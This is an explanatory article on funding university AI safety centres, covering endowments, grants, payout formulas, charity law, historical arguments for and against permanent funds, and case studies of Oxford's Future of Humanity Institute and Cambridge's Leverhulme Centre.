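# Endowments, Named Gifts and Long-Term Funding of University AI Safety Centres

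## How a university AI safety centre is paid for

A university AI safety centre is a unit whose stated purpose includes reducing harm from artificial intelligence. Some centres work on technical questions, such as how to stop an AI system from pursuing aims its makers never intended. Others work on AI ethics, AI regulation, or existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. Well-known examples are the Future of Humanity Institute, which worked at Oxford from 2005 to 2024, and two centres at Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Such centres depend heavily on gifts and grants, which range from money meant to last as long as the university to funding that runs out after three years.

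### The centre and its host university

A university AI safety centre is seldom a separate legal body, so it usually cannot own property, employ anyone or sign a contract. The host university, usually acting through a faculty or department, employs the researchers, signs the gift agreement (the contract that fixes what a donor's money is for and who decides how to spend it), and keeps the money in its own accounts under a heading for the centre.

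A university AI safety centre is a very small part of a very large charity. The University of Cambridge, an exempt charity, reported income of £2.66 billion for 2024–25, including its publishing and examinations business, and an average of 20,129 full-time-equivalent staff. Research grants and contracts brought in £605.0 million, and donations and endowments £107.3 million. A centre that spends £1 million a year spends less than a two-thousandth of the university's total income. A director who raises all of that money may still need the faculty's agreement to advertise a post.

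The university can also close the centre. Oxford set up the Future of Humanity Institute for an initial three years, and it lasted nineteen. According to the institute, the Faculty of Philosophy, which it belonged to, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Oxford's statement, quoted by a reader in the LessWrong forum thread *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, called it "a research centre in the Faculty of Philosophy", and a centre with that status has no trustees of its own who could refuse to close it.

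Lines of authority are not always clear. The Oxford Martin School's announcement *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) names the school, which is an interdisciplinary part of the university, as the institute's parent organisation. However, the faculty controlled the institute's hiring at the end.

A team that wants to sign its own contracts has to leave its university. The Future of Humanity Institute's AI governance group left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) attributes the move to restrictions from the faculty's administration. He worked at the institute for most of its existence and warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. Teams that stay often receive in-kind contributions from their host university, such as staff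 time, studentships or office space, and they have access to its students. From 2018 the institute paid scholarships to doctoral students from nearly every division of Oxford and involved them in its research.

### The kinds of money

An endowment is a gift that the university invests and keeps, spending only a share of its value each year (the payout rate, commonly about 4 to 5 per cent). A donor who wanted to fund a small AI safety team permanently would endow it. The Future of Humanity Institute seems never to have had an endowment, because Sandberg's account of its income lists only grants and donations.

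An endowed chair is a professorship with its own endowment, which may cover all or part of its cost. A chair in AI safety would work like older chairs in other subjects. At Cambridge, the fund for the Leigh Trapnell Professorship of Quantum Physics held £6.1 million of permanent capital at the end of July 2025, and the university spent £267,826 from it over the year. The fund for the much older Lucasian professorship of mathematics held £236,534 and yielded £9,082, far less than a professor's salary, so the university has to fund the rest from other sources.

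An expendable gift is a donation that the university may spend in full, for example on salaries or a building. Before 2016, a few private individuals gave the Future of Humanity Institute £760,000, about a fifth of its funding up to then.

Grants come with an end date. A core grant supports a whole centre, which decides within broad limits what to work on. In 2018 the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy awarded the institute £13.3 million, which Sandberg describes as unrestricted. A project grant pays for one specified piece of research. In 2015 the institute's researchers won $1.8 million in the first round of AI safety grants from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and they later won €2 million from the European Research Council to study how to make decisions under radical uncertainty.

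The type of funding affects what researchers study. One of the institute's first projects, from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. Staff wrote the reports the funder required and tried to keep some time for the questions they cared about more. In those early years, Sandberg recalls, researchers sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills. After the Open Philanthropy grants, they could expand in the directions they thought most useful.

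Either kind of grant may be renewable, meaning that another may follow but none is promised. The institute's first funder, James Martin, supported it through the Oxford school now named after him. A multi-year grant and several extensions totalled £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, and a second award of £1.2 million covered 2012 to 2014.

People also use the word "endowment" for other kinds of money. At least one online reference entry credits the Leverhulme Centre with an endowment of £10 million, but the Oxford Martin School, a partner in the centre, announced the same sum in December 2015 as a ten-year grant from the Leverhulme Trust. Professionals also define the word differently. Dryburgh (2017), in *The Law of Endowments*, a guide for American charities, observes that a donor thinks of an endowment as money of which the charity spends only the income, an accountant as a permanently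 restricted fund, and a lawyer as a fund that the charity may not wholly spend at present because of the terms of the gift. A university can also choose to treat money it is free to spend as an endowment. Lawyers call this a quasi-endowment, and the university can generally lift the restriction it imposed. The practical test for a centre is whether a donor's written terms oblige the university to keep the capital.

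### How an endowment pays out

Universities usually pool their endowments in one large investment fund and give each endowment units in the pool, much as a unit trust does for savers. Every year the university pays out a percentage of what the units are worth. It takes an average over several years, so that one bad year on the markets does not upset every budget. With a three-year average the sum is:

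yearly spending = payout rate × (value now + value a year ago + value two years ago) ÷ 3

Suppose an endowment has been worth £10 million for some time, falls to £8 million in a single year, and stays there. A payout of 4 per cent of the current value would drop at once from £400,000 to £320,000. A payout of 4 per cent of the three-year average value would fall to about £373,000 in the first year, £347,000 in the second and £320,000 in the third, giving the centre two years to prepare for the full cut.

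Universities differ in the details of how they calculate endowment payouts. BYU's *Endowment Payout Policy*, from Brigham Young University in Utah, sets the 2025 payout at 4.5 per cent of an average of twelve quarterly values. That average ends five quarters earlier, so a fall in the markets takes more than a year to affect the payout. Michigan State University's *CIF Programmatic Spending Policy Calculation* multiplies an average unit value of $9.32 over twenty quarters by 4.80 per cent, which gives about 45 cents a unit for the financial year to June 2026. The UC Berkeley Foundation (2026), which manages endowments for the Berkeley campus of the University of California, pays 4 per cent of a five-year average and may move the rate between 3.5 and 4.75 per cent. Cambridge's formula uses inflation as well as the value of the investments. It is meant to keep the payout's purchasing power constant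 over the long term, according to the Cambridge University Reporter's *Cambridge University Endowment Fund*.

For the payout to last, the investments have to earn enough. Each year the real worth of the fund (its worth after allowing for inflation) changes by roughly

return after fees − inflation − payout rate

and it holds steady only if the return, after inflation and fees, is at least equal to the payout rate. With a payout of 4 per cent and inflation of 3 per cent, the fund must return 7 per cent a year after fees. Other charges raise the bar. The UC Berkeley Foundation takes a further 0.8 per cent for what it calls cost recovery, and it caps total spending, including the expenses of its investment company, at 5.75 per cent of the average value. An endowment there needs a real return of about 4.8 per cent, on top of the investment company's expenses, just to stand still.

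An endowment's return after inflation does not always cover its payout. UCIM's *Cambridge University Endowment Fund 2024 Annual Review* (2024), from the university's own investment company, gives a target return of inflation plus 5 per cent after fees and a payout of about 4 per cent, which leaves a margin of one point. Over the ten years to June 2024, the fund returned 9.2 per cent a year against a target of 8.1. That target implies inflation of about 3.1 per cent, so the real return was about 6 per cent, well above the payout. In the four years from July 2020, the fund returned 8.8 per cent a year against a target of 10.7, which implies inflation of about 5.7 per cent. Despite the good headline return, the real return was only about 3 per cent, less than the payout.

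American universities appear to have a thinner margin between what their endowments earn and what they spend. The NACUBO-Commonfund study, a yearly survey by an association of university finance officers and an investment firm, covered 657 institutions for the year to June 2025. They spent 4.9 per cent of their endowments on average, and their returns over 25 years averaged 6.6 per cent a year. US inflation averaged about 2.5 per cent over the same period, so the real return was about 4 per cent. An endowment earning that return could have paid out 4 per cent a year indefinitely, but paying out 4.9 per cent would have slowly reduced its real value unless new gifts made up the difference.

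Suppose a centre receives a gift of £10 million. The university can endow it and pay out 4 per cent a year, or spend it in equal parts over ten years. The table shows both options in today's money, with the endowment earning a real return of 4 per cent and, for simplicity, money waiting to be spent only keeping pace with inflation.

| | Endowed at 4 per cent | Spent over ten years |
|---|---|---|
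| Yearly budget, years 1 to 10 | £400,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Yearly budget from year 11 | £400,000 | nothing |
| Total spent after 10 years | £4 million | £10 million |
| Total spent after 25 years | £10 million | £10 million |
| Total spent after 50 years | £20 million | £10 million |
| Capital left | £10 million | nothing |

If a researcher costs £100,000 a year with overheads, the donor can fund four posts permanently or ten posts for a decade. The endowment takes 25 years to pay out as much in total as the ten-year gift. The table slightly understates what the ten-year gift could pay, because it leaves out the returns a university would earn by investing the unspent part. At the same real return of 4 per cent, the ten-year plan could pay about £1.23 million a year, roughly three times the endowment's payout.

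The figures in the endowed column also depend on the fund's real return. If that return is 3 per cent and the university keeps paying out 4 per cent, the fund shrinks by about 1 per cent a year. After 25 years it is worth about £7.8 million in today's money, and the centre receives a little over £310,000 a year.

### What permanence means in law

An endowment fund is permanent if the university must keep the capital and expendable if it may spend it. Either kind can be restricted, meaning the money is for a stated purpose. The University of Cambridge and its subsidiaries held £2.76 billion as endowments in July 2025. Of this, £1.96 billion was permanent and restricted, £763 million was expendable and restricted, and only £42 million was permanent and unrestricted. Cambridge may therefore spend the capital of more than a quarter of what it counts as endowment, but only on the stated purposes.

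In England and Wales, the Charity Commission's *Permanent endowment* defines the term as property that a charity must keep rather than spend. This covers money for investment, and land or buildings for a particular use, such as a school. The Commission expects incorporated charities, which include bodies created by royal charter or statute, to hold permanent endowment on trust. A university that does so is a trustee and must use the fund for the trust's purpose.

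Under the standard English rules, a charity may spend the income from its investments, but any rise in their value becomes part of the capital. Legislation in 2013 gave charities the power to adopt a "total return" approach. The Charity Commission's *Total return investment for permanently endowed charities* explains that a charity that adopts this approach may also use growth in value as income. A payout set as a percentage of the fund's whole value fits this approach much better than the standard rules.

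Trustees can sometimes spend permanent capital. If a fund is worth £25,000 or less, they can resolve to do so on their own authority, once they are satisfied that spending the capital would serve the fund's purposes more effectively than spending the income alone. For a larger fund they also need the Commission's authority, and must tell it about any wishes the donor expressed and how circumstances have changed. The Commission replies within 60 days, though it may reply with more questions. Trustees may also borrow up to a quarter of a fund without the Commission's authority, if the fund's governing document does not forbid this and they repay within twenty years. A university with a £10 million endowment for AI safety could therefore decide to borrow up to £2.5 million, more than six years' payout.

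Changing the purpose of a permanent endowment also requires the Commission's authority. Before the Charities Act 2022 came fully into force, the law firm Pinsent Masons wrote that applying for a formal Commission scheme could be time-consuming. Institutions could change the purposes of some smaller funds themselves, but the new purposes had to be as similar in character to the old ones as was practical.

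In the United States, the states set endowment law, and nearly all of them have enacted some version of the *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* (2006), a model statute drafted by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. The act defines an endowment fund as one that the institution may not wholly spend on a current basis because of the terms of the gift. The fund need not be permanent; a donor can ask for it to last twenty years, for example, and the university then spends down the capital over that time. If the donor writes "endowment" or "only the income" without setting a time limit, the fund is permanent.

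The act sets no fixed line between income and capital. A university may spend what is prudent after weighing factors such as the fund's intended life, inflation, expected returns and the university's other resources. States can add a rule that treats spending more than 7 per cent of a fund's average value in one year as imprudent unless the institution produces evidence to the contrary. California, Berkeley's home state, has adopted this rule, according to Adler & Colvin's *The Law of Endowments*, but Kansas left it out. The rule discourages hasty spending, but 7 per cent is a poor guide to what a fund can sustain, since the drafters had seen evidence that few funds could sustain more than 5 per cent.

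An American donor who is still alive can agree in writing to release or change a restriction. Otherwise, the university must usually go to court. Under the doctrine of cy pres, a court may change a purpose that has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful to one close to the original. The state's attorney general receives notice and may take part to protect both the donor's intent and the public interest. If a fund is both small and old, the university can make the change itself after notifying the attorney general.

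The wording of the gift agreement matters a great deal because, according to NCCUSL, only written terms bind an American institution. If the agreement is for "research on artificial intelligence", the university may lawfully spend the money on AI research that has nothing to do with safety. If it is for one particular technical method, the fund may well outlast the method, and the university will need a court's approval or the donor's consent to use the money for anything else.

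A university that closes its AI safety centre keeps any endowment restricted to the study of AI risk, and must still spend the payout on that purpose, perhaps in another department, until it obtains a lawful change of purpose. The restriction does not give the centre's staff a similar claim to their jobs. A donor who also wants to protect the centre has to write that into the gift agreement, for example with a clause that returns the money if the fund's purposes fail.

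## Three views on how such centres should be funded

People have argued about permanent funding for scholars for more than 250 years, and most of their arguments recur in the debate over AI safety centres. Some hold that donors should endow such centres so that the money never runs out. Others want every gift to end on a fixed date, after which the centre has to persuade someone to fund it again. A third group is more concerned with where the money comes from than how long it lasts, and objects to both kinds of private funding, especially from technology companies.

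### The case for endowment

The economist James Tobin gave the classic statement of this case in *What Is Permanent Endowment Income?* (1974). He wrote that the trustees of an endowed university are "the guardians of the future against the claims of the present". They assume the university is immortal and ask how much it can spend each year without ever having to cut back. They have a zero rate of time preference, so a year of research half a century from now matters to them as much as this year's.

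It follows that the university may spend only as much as leaves the endowment able to support the same activities indefinitely, which in practice means its return after inflation. The university also may not increase spending in expectation of future gifts, so a new activity has to wait until someone has given the capital for it. Under Tobin's rules, an AI safety centre whose £10 million endowment pays for four researchers cannot hire a fifth until donors have added £2.5 million. Hansmann (1990), in *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?*, quotes Tobin at length and points out that Tobin may have been describing how trustees think without agreeing with them.

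In return for this caution, a centre can make long-term commitments. A lecturer appointed at 35 may stay for thirty years, which even a ten-year grant cannot cover. *Why do universities have endowments?* (2011), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, lists credible commitments to good staff and programmes among the reasons universities hold on to their money, along with prestige and rankings. Endowment also gives researchers secure salaries, so they can spend less of each year on grant applications and do not have to choose topics to attract funding, as staff at the Future of Humanity Institute sometimes did.

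Supporters also expect secure funding to protect research that is out of favour. Crooked Timber's *Private University Endowments* (2008) quotes the legal scholar Lawrence Solum, who defended the very large endowments of American research universities on this ground. Much of what those universities produce is new knowledge that intellectual property law cannot protect. Solum thought stable institutions that could choose research by academic values, without having to follow markets or elections, were a great social good. AI safety research fits his description fairly well. A published method for detecting deception by an AI system helps every developer, including those that paid nothing towards it, and a government may lose interest in the subject after the next election.

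Hansmann describes a related motive, the wish to pass on values. Donors who fear that a later generation will care too little about something they prize can fund an institution now to preserve it. His examples include freedom of inquiry and the religious creeds of Harvard and Yale in the nineteenth century. A donor might endow a post in AI safety for fear that public concern will fade while the risks remain, or that companies will hire away most of the people who study them.

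### Hansmann's tests

Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, noticed that people had written a great deal about how universities should invest their endowments and how much they should spend each year, but very little about why they should have endowments. Donors' restrictions explained only part of the saving, since in 1985 about a third of the average American university's endowment was money the university had chosen to save and was free to spend. Hansmann examined the usual reasons for saving and concluded that the most common one was among the weakest.

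That reason was fairness between generations. Hansmann argued that if the economy keeps growing, later students will be richer than present ones, so a university that saves takes from the poorer to give to the richer. He allowed that saving might still be justified on grounds of efficiency. University endowments had earned about 4 per cent a year after inflation over sixty years, while American output per head had grown by about 2 per cent, so the money might do more good later even though it would help people who were better off.

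Hansmann also doubted the efficiency case. Demand for a university's work may fall, or the university may decline, and either possibility is a reason to prefer spending now. In Tobin's account, trustees ignore future gifts, which Hansmann thought little better than ignoring future tuition fees. Research is also an investment, so a university that adds a dollar to its endowment for future generations is betting that stocks and bonds will benefit them more than spending that dollar on a laboratory or library would.

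Not all of these objections apply to an AI safety centre. The people who stand to gain from research on AI risk are mostly not the centre's students, and a donor who fears that AI could cause a catastrophe cannot assume that later generations will be better off. Hansmann's objection about transfers from poor to rich is therefore much weaker here. His point about research as an investment is somewhat stronger, because safety research is most valuable if it is done before the systems it concerns arrive.

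Hansmann took the idea of a reserve against bad times more seriously. A university cannot sell shares, its buildings make poor collateral, and it cannot easily dismiss tenured staff. In 1986 Yale's endowment was 4.4 times its annual budget. He calculated that if the federal government had withdrawn all its support, roughly a quarter of that budget, Yale could have made up the loss from its endowment for twenty years, or for about eight using only the part free of donors' restrictions.

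In practice Yale made little use of this reserve when it needed one. Its budget hardly grew in real terms between 1970 and 1980, yet the university withdrew a net 2.21 per cent of the endowment a year, down from 3.40 per cent in the late 1960s. Share prices had fallen, which made it a bad time to sell, and Hansmann thought the episode hard to interpret. But he also saw a contradiction in how universities spend: the endowment should protect the budget when markets fall, but a university that pays out a fixed percentage of its endowment's value has to cut its budget to protect the endowment.

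An AI safety centre would have even less freedom to draw on its capital than Yale had. Suppose a centre employs ten researchers with £400,000 a year from a £10 million permanent endowment and £600,000 a year from grants. If the grants stop, the endowment still pays for four researchers, but the director cannot spend the £10 million to keep the other six. An expendable reserve of £1 million would pay all six for twenty months while the director looked for another funder.

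The historical evidence on independence is mixed. Between 1700 and 1800, Harvard received 55 per cent of its income from the Massachusetts legislature, and Yale received large sums from Connecticut's. Both legislatures put pressure on the universities over educational policy, often over religion, and sometimes cut funding when the universities resisted. Public funding ended in the early nineteenth century. Harvard and Yale then built endowments from private gifts, and by the 1840s these supplied more than 40 per cent of their income. Influence over both universities passed from politicians to donors, and Boston's business elite came to dominate Harvard's administration.

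Hansmann doubted that universities still saved to protect their independence in the twentieth century. Yale's endowment shrank relative to its budget when federal money became important after the Second World War, whereas a university worried about political pressure would presumably have built its endowment up. A large endowment also attracts politicians' attention. Tait (2025), in *Revisiting Henry Hansmann*, returned to Hansmann's article when American lawmakers were considering raising the tax on some universities' endowments from 1.4 per cent to as much as 21 per cent. Congress settled on a top rate of 8 per cent that July.

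Hansmann also considered motives that have little to do with scholarship. Some donors want a kind of personal immortality. Professors and administrators like secure jobs. Trustees, who often come from business, can judge an investment fund more easily than a physics department and may come to treat the fund's growth as the university's purpose. He concluded that he could not tell whether the endowments of the big private universities were too large or too small. He thought the better reasons for having one were to keep a financial reserve, protect the university's reputation over the long run, preserve intellectual freedom and pass on values. But he saw little sign that universities managed their endowments with these in mind.

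One of his minor points matters a good deal to a small centre. Large gifts arrive irregularly, so it makes sense to spread each one over several years to keep spending steady. This justifies holding the money for a while, but not permanently, so a donor who accepts only this argument would do better to fund ten years of a centre's salaries than to give it an endowment.

### The case for an end date

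Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, who later ran France's finances under Louis XVI, attacked permanent funds in "Fondation", a 1757 article in the French *Encyclopédie*. By a foundation he meant money set aside for ever for a purpose such as a hospital, an academy, a prize or the saying of masses. His first objection, in the English translation in *Encyclopedic Liberty*, is the founder's ignorance. To do lasting good, a founder has to identify the real causes of a social evil, distinguish cures from measures that only relieve symptoms, and foresee the gift's side effects. Turgot doubted that even the best minds of his day could do this.

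He thought even a well-designed foundation would decay, because founders cannot hand down their zeal. A first-time visitor to a hospital ward feels horror and pity, while the staff who work there every day give out food and medicine mechanically. A guaranteed income makes this worse, because nobody has to earn it. Inspectors do not solve the problem, since they grow idle too and need inspectors of their own.

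Turgot also knew about inflation. The French pound had once been worth twelve ounces of silver and had fallen to less than a seventy-third of that, and silver itself bought far less than it had before Europeans reached America. A hospital that lost income this way would cut sickbeds and keep paying its chaplains. An old fund can still fall far behind the cost of what it was meant to support, as the one for Cambridge's Lucasian professorship has. A centre whose income has shrunk can likewise cut researchers and keep its administrators.

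The article's most relevant point for AI is that society's needs change. Turgot observed that Europe was still covered with leper hospitals long after leprosy had almost disappeared. A useless foundation survives because some people live off it and defend it, while everyone else is slow to notice that it is useless and slower still to act. An endowment for studying one type of AI system could guarantee a centre's income long after developers had moved on to another.

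Turgot preferred voluntary subscriptions. Citizens who cared about a problem would pay for as long as it lasted, and they would see how the managers spent the money and stop paying if it was misused. He pointed to associations of this kind in Britain and Ireland, and to the French town of Bayeux, whose inhabitants had pooled their money to provide work for beggars who could work and alms for those who could not. He also held that governments had every right to redirect or abolish old foundations, because short-sighted individuals had no right to bind people not yet born.

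Adam Smith made a similar case about university teachers in Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He argued that people exert themselves roughly in proportion to their need to. A teacher who lives on students' fees has to earn their good opinion, but one with an endowed salary and no fees earns the same however badly he teaches. If teachers supervise one another, each will overlook the others' neglect in return for the same favour. Smith wrote that most of the professors at Oxford had for many years given up even the pretence of teaching. He also wrote that the richest and best-endowed universities had been the slowest to adopt new learning, and that some poorer ones adopted it more readily because their teachers depended on their reputations and had to keep up with current opinion.

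However, Smith also gives reasons to be wary of renewable grants. He thought that outside supervisors, such as a bishop or a minister of state, could make a teacher give a certain number of lectures but seldom understood the subject well enough to judge the lectures. A teacher whose post depended on such supervisors would learn to flatter them. A grantmaker who decides every three years whether to renew a centre's funding is more like Smith's minister than like a student who has attended the lectures. Smith also conceded that universities, even when they taught badly, covered some important subjects that nobody would commonly have taught otherwise. Research on AI risk, which has few paying customers, may be another such subject.

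Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, acted on these ideas. In April 1928 he gave his foundation about $2 million in shares, which raised its assets to some $20 million, and told the trustees to spend everything within 25 years of his death. He then set out his views in the *Saturday Evening Post* in January 1929 and in "The Principles of Public Giving" in the *Atlantic Monthly* that May. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald's Crusade*, adapted by Rosenwald's grandson Peter Ascoli from his own biography of Rosenwald, describes this campaign.

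Rosenwald had two main reasons, which JTA's *J. D. B. News Letter* (1929) quotes from the first article. He thought that storing up money for the distant future showed a lack of confidence in later generations, who would be as humane and able as his own and could meet their own needs. He also disliked the idea that the fortunes of his day might still shape the nation's affairs in five hundred or a thousand years. His favourite example was a fund that Bryan Mullanphy left to help travellers stranded in St Louis on their way west by covered wagon. After the railways arrived, the travellers stopped coming and the money sat unused because nobody could legally spend it on anything else. Rosenwald avoided endowing universities for the same reason, and told JTA that it was foolhardy to forecast what society would need in a hundred years.

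Rosenwald proposed that trustees be free to spend up to 5 or 10 per cent of the capital in any year, on top of the income, if they saw a good use for it. Suppose an AI safety centre held £10 million on those terms, earned 4 per cent a year after inflation, and spent that return plus 5 per cent of the capital each year. Its budget would start at £900,000 a year, more than twice the £400,000 that a permanent endowment would pay. The budget would then shrink by 5 per cent a year and fall below £400,000 in the seventeenth year. After 25 years, about £2.8 million of the capital would be left.

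Most people who wrote to Rosenwald about the *Atlantic* article agreed with him. The president of Harvard, A. Lawrence Lowell, was less sure that future generations would be as generous as the present one. Another correspondent, Bernhard Osterlonk, predicted that the argument would not sway donors who wanted a monument to themselves. Ascoli thinks the campaign had little lasting effect, since charities seek endowments as eagerly as ever. In 1969 two members of Congress proposed a law requiring new foundations to close within 25 years of the donor's death, but Congress did not adopt it. A study from the Capital Research Center (1998), an American think tank, favoured the same limit but as a voluntary choice for donors. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation, Rosenwald's fund closed in 1948, sixteen years after he died.

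Turgot, Smith and Rosenwald relied on examples, and they naturally picked funds that had gone wrong. None of them compared a fair sample of permanent funds with a similar sample of temporary ones. Several of their examples show the danger of a narrow purpose as much as that of permanence. If Mullanphy had left his money to help poor travellers in general, the trustees could have kept spending it after the railways came.

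Donors to AI safety have often given much as Rosenwald would have wished, whether or not they share his reasons. James Martin, for example, could have stopped paying for the Future of Humanity Institute each time a grant ran out. But a funder can use renewal to reward good work only if it can recognise that work within a few years. That is hard when the research concerns AI systems that nobody has built yet, and a centre may have a better chance of renewal if it publishes papers steadily than if it works slowly on a harder problem.

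### The case against private money

The third group faults both endowments and short grants for letting a private donor choose what to pay for. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) makes this argument about technology companies, comparing their dealings with universities to those of the tobacco companies. In the 1950s, as evidence that smoking causes cancer reached the public, American cigarette makers set up a research committee and began to fund academic scientists. This made the companies look responsible and helped them present the science as unsettled.

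The Abdallas argue that big technology companies use research funding in similar ways. They say the funding improves the companies' public image, gives them influence over university events and decisions, affects which questions individual researchers study, and helps the companies find sympathetic academics whose views they can promote. This can work without anyone falsifying results, because a company can give more to researchers whose work it likes, and other researchers who need grants will notice.

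The Abdallas searched public information about the funding of computer science faculty at four leading North American universities: Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. More than half of the AI researchers whose funding they could trace had received money from big technology companies. The share was higher when they also counted earlier jobs and support during graduate study.

These counts show that the money is common, but not that it changes anyone's conclusions. Testing that would require comparing the work of researchers who took the money with that of similar researchers who did not. The counts also treat a modest award and a multi-million-dollar gift alike. Four elite computer science departments are an uncertain guide to AI safety centres, some of which belong to other faculties, as the Future of Humanity Institute did. The comparison with tobacco is also limited, because cigarette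 companies had little to gain from an honest answer about cancer, whereas an AI company needs some safety research to make its products work. The risk that funding influences conclusions is greater for research on whether companies should build a system at all, or on how governments should regulate them.

Similar doubts arise about rich individuals. Some critics of the financier Stephen Schwarzman's gift to Oxford, part of which pays for an Institute for Ethics in AI, objected to Schwarzman himself. A donor's influence depends partly on how long the gift lasts. A donor who endows a centre has most influence before signing the gift agreement, when the university still wants the money, and much less afterwards. A donor who gives renewable grants regains influence each time a grant nears its end. But a university that hopes for a second gift from the same donor may be careful not to offend them,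 and Harvard's history suggests that donors to an endowment can keep their influence for a long time.

Critics of private funding have proposed several remedies, the most far-reaching of which is to replace it with public money. This would cut the tie to companies and donors, but it would also bring back the pressures that Harvard and Yale felt from their legislatures. Public funders also steer research in less dramatic ways. The Future of Humanity Institute's early EU project, for example, competed for staff time with questions that the researchers cared about more. A centre with several funders is safer than one that depends on a single funder, whether the money is public or private.

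Pooled funds would still use private money, but donors would not choose which centres received it. Several companies or philanthropists would pay into one fund, and independent academics would award the grants, so no centre would owe its income to a particular donor. Much would depend on who appointed the academics. Donors who disliked the results could also stop contributing, unless they had endowed the fund at the start.

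Disclosure is the easiest remedy. The Abdallas want researchers to publish their sources of funding, so that readers and governments can take them into account when they seek advice. Universities could do the same for gift agreements. Disclosure would have made the Abdallas' count easier and more complete. But it would not reduce a centre's need for the money, or reveal when a researcher avoids a subject for fear of losing a grant.

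### Where the views part

The three groups disagree about whether long-term money makes a centre last. Supporters of endowment expect a centre with permanent income to outlive one that depends on renewals. Rosenwald's followers reply that an institution can survive without being useful, and that a good centre will find new donors. Both sides tend to overlook the host university, which can close a centre that still has money.

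They also disagree about independence, partly because they worry about different people. Solum wanted to protect scholars from markets and politicians, Smith wanted teachers to answer to their students, and the Abdallas want to protect researchers from companies. An endowment may free a centre from its donor but leave it just as dependent on its faculty for permission to hire.

The third dispute is about whether a centre will keep working on AI safety. Defenders of endowment believe a written purpose will keep it on the subject after research fashions change. Turgot would have expected the staff to lose interest but continue drawing their salaries. A funder who renews grants every few years can make work on AI safety a condition of renewal, but can also decide to fund a different subject.

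The last dispute is about when to spend the money. Tobin's trustees value research in fifty years as highly as research today, and some philanthropists go further, arguing for investing money now to give more away later. If AI advances as fast as many forecasters expect, most of the research that could make a difference may have to happen within the next few years, by which time a permanent endowment would have paid out only a small part of its value.

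## A ten-year grant: the Leverhulme Centre at Cambridge

In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research, awarded the University of Cambridge £10 million over ten years to start a centre on artificial intelligence. That is longer than most research grants last, but a centre funded this way must still find other money eventually. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in October 2016 and reached its tenth anniversary in 2026. It works mainly on AI ethics, although its founders were also concerned about the long-term risks of AI.

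### The founding of the centre

The proposal came from staff at two existing Cambridge centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and CRASSH, which supports research in the arts, humanities and social sciences. According to Trinity College Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures*, the Trust had asked universities for "bold, disruptive thinking", and it set up four centres in response. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, led the new AI centre, with the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy.

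The centre also had partners, which it called spokes, at three other universities. *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) names their leaders as Nick Bostrom at Oxford, Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London. The centre's link to Oxford was the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped write the proposal, expected the grant to create about ten postdoctoral posts across the four universities and elsewhere, most starting in April 2017.

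The grant came to £1 million a year on average. To provide that from an endowment with a 4 per cent payout, the Trust would have had to give Cambridge £25 million.

Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the safe and beneficial development of AI would be at the core of the centre's work, but the remit he described went beyond catastrophic risk to include autonomous weapons and the philosophical questions that machines more intelligent than people would raise. In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, Price counted ten projects from his time as academic director, most of which employed at least one postdoctoral researcher. Some were technical, such as those on how to align AI reliably with human values or make the decisions of machine learning systems understandable. Others were in the social sciences and humanities, including one on AI and democracy and one on the stories people tell about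 AI.

The founders intended the centre to continue beyond ten years. Ó hÉigeartaigh said they would try to build longer-lasting funding on top of the grant. He also hoped that a decade of secure money would help make the subject one in which talented people could expect lasting careers.

### How the Trust chooses its centres

The Trust holds competitions for research centres only when it chooses to. It made awards in 2021 and March 2025, and the next round opens in February 2027. A centre whose money is running out therefore cannot count on a competition being open.

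Each university may lead only one bid, so researchers first have to compete with their own colleagues. For the 2021 round, the University of Oxford's *Leverhulme Research Centres* asked applicants for a five-page description by 22 February, and a panel would then pick one proposal to send to the Trust by 16 April. Glasgow has allowed much more time for 2027. The University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Centenary Research Centres 2027* gave applicants until 3 December 2026 to submit their internal forms, and a panel will choose between them in late January. The winners then have until June to send the Trust an outline proposal, and unsuccessful applicants can try to join bids led by other universities.

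The Trust pays up to £1 million a year for between five and ten years, and each centre must have a named director. Applicants choose their own subject, within limits listed in *Restricted Call*, a notice from C2D3, Cambridge's centre for data-driven research. The Trust will not fund studies of disease, illness or disability in people or animals, or research intended to inform clinical practice or lead to medical applications. A centre on the safety of AI systems that diagnose patients would probably be ineligible, but these exclusions would not apply to one studying deception by AI systems in general.

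The Trust also expects a centre to draw on the social sciences and humanities, and does not want bids framed mainly in terms of the physical or life sciences. This suited the Cambridge proposal, which brought philosophers together with computer scientists. A laboratory that did only technical work on AI safety would find it harder to win a grant. A centre must not duplicate work already under way at a similar scale elsewhere, whether a research council or a university funds it.

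### What the host university has to add

A university that wins one of these grants also has to contribute a good deal of its own resources, much of it in kind, chiefly academics' time. The University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Research Centres Briefing* (2026) gives unusually precise figures for what its departments should expect. These are Glasgow's planning assumptions for the 2027 call, based on earlier rounds because the Trust had not yet published new guidance. Cambridge did not accept its 2015 grant on these terms.

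Glasgow expects the Trust to fund replacement teaching for the centre's director and research leaders, up to 0.33 of a full-time post over three years. If that means a third of a post in each of the three years, the grant would cover one year of a director's teaching in a decade. The director's department would have to give up the rest of the time without payment. Academics who join the project without a leadership role get no replacement teaching, so their departments contribute all of their time.

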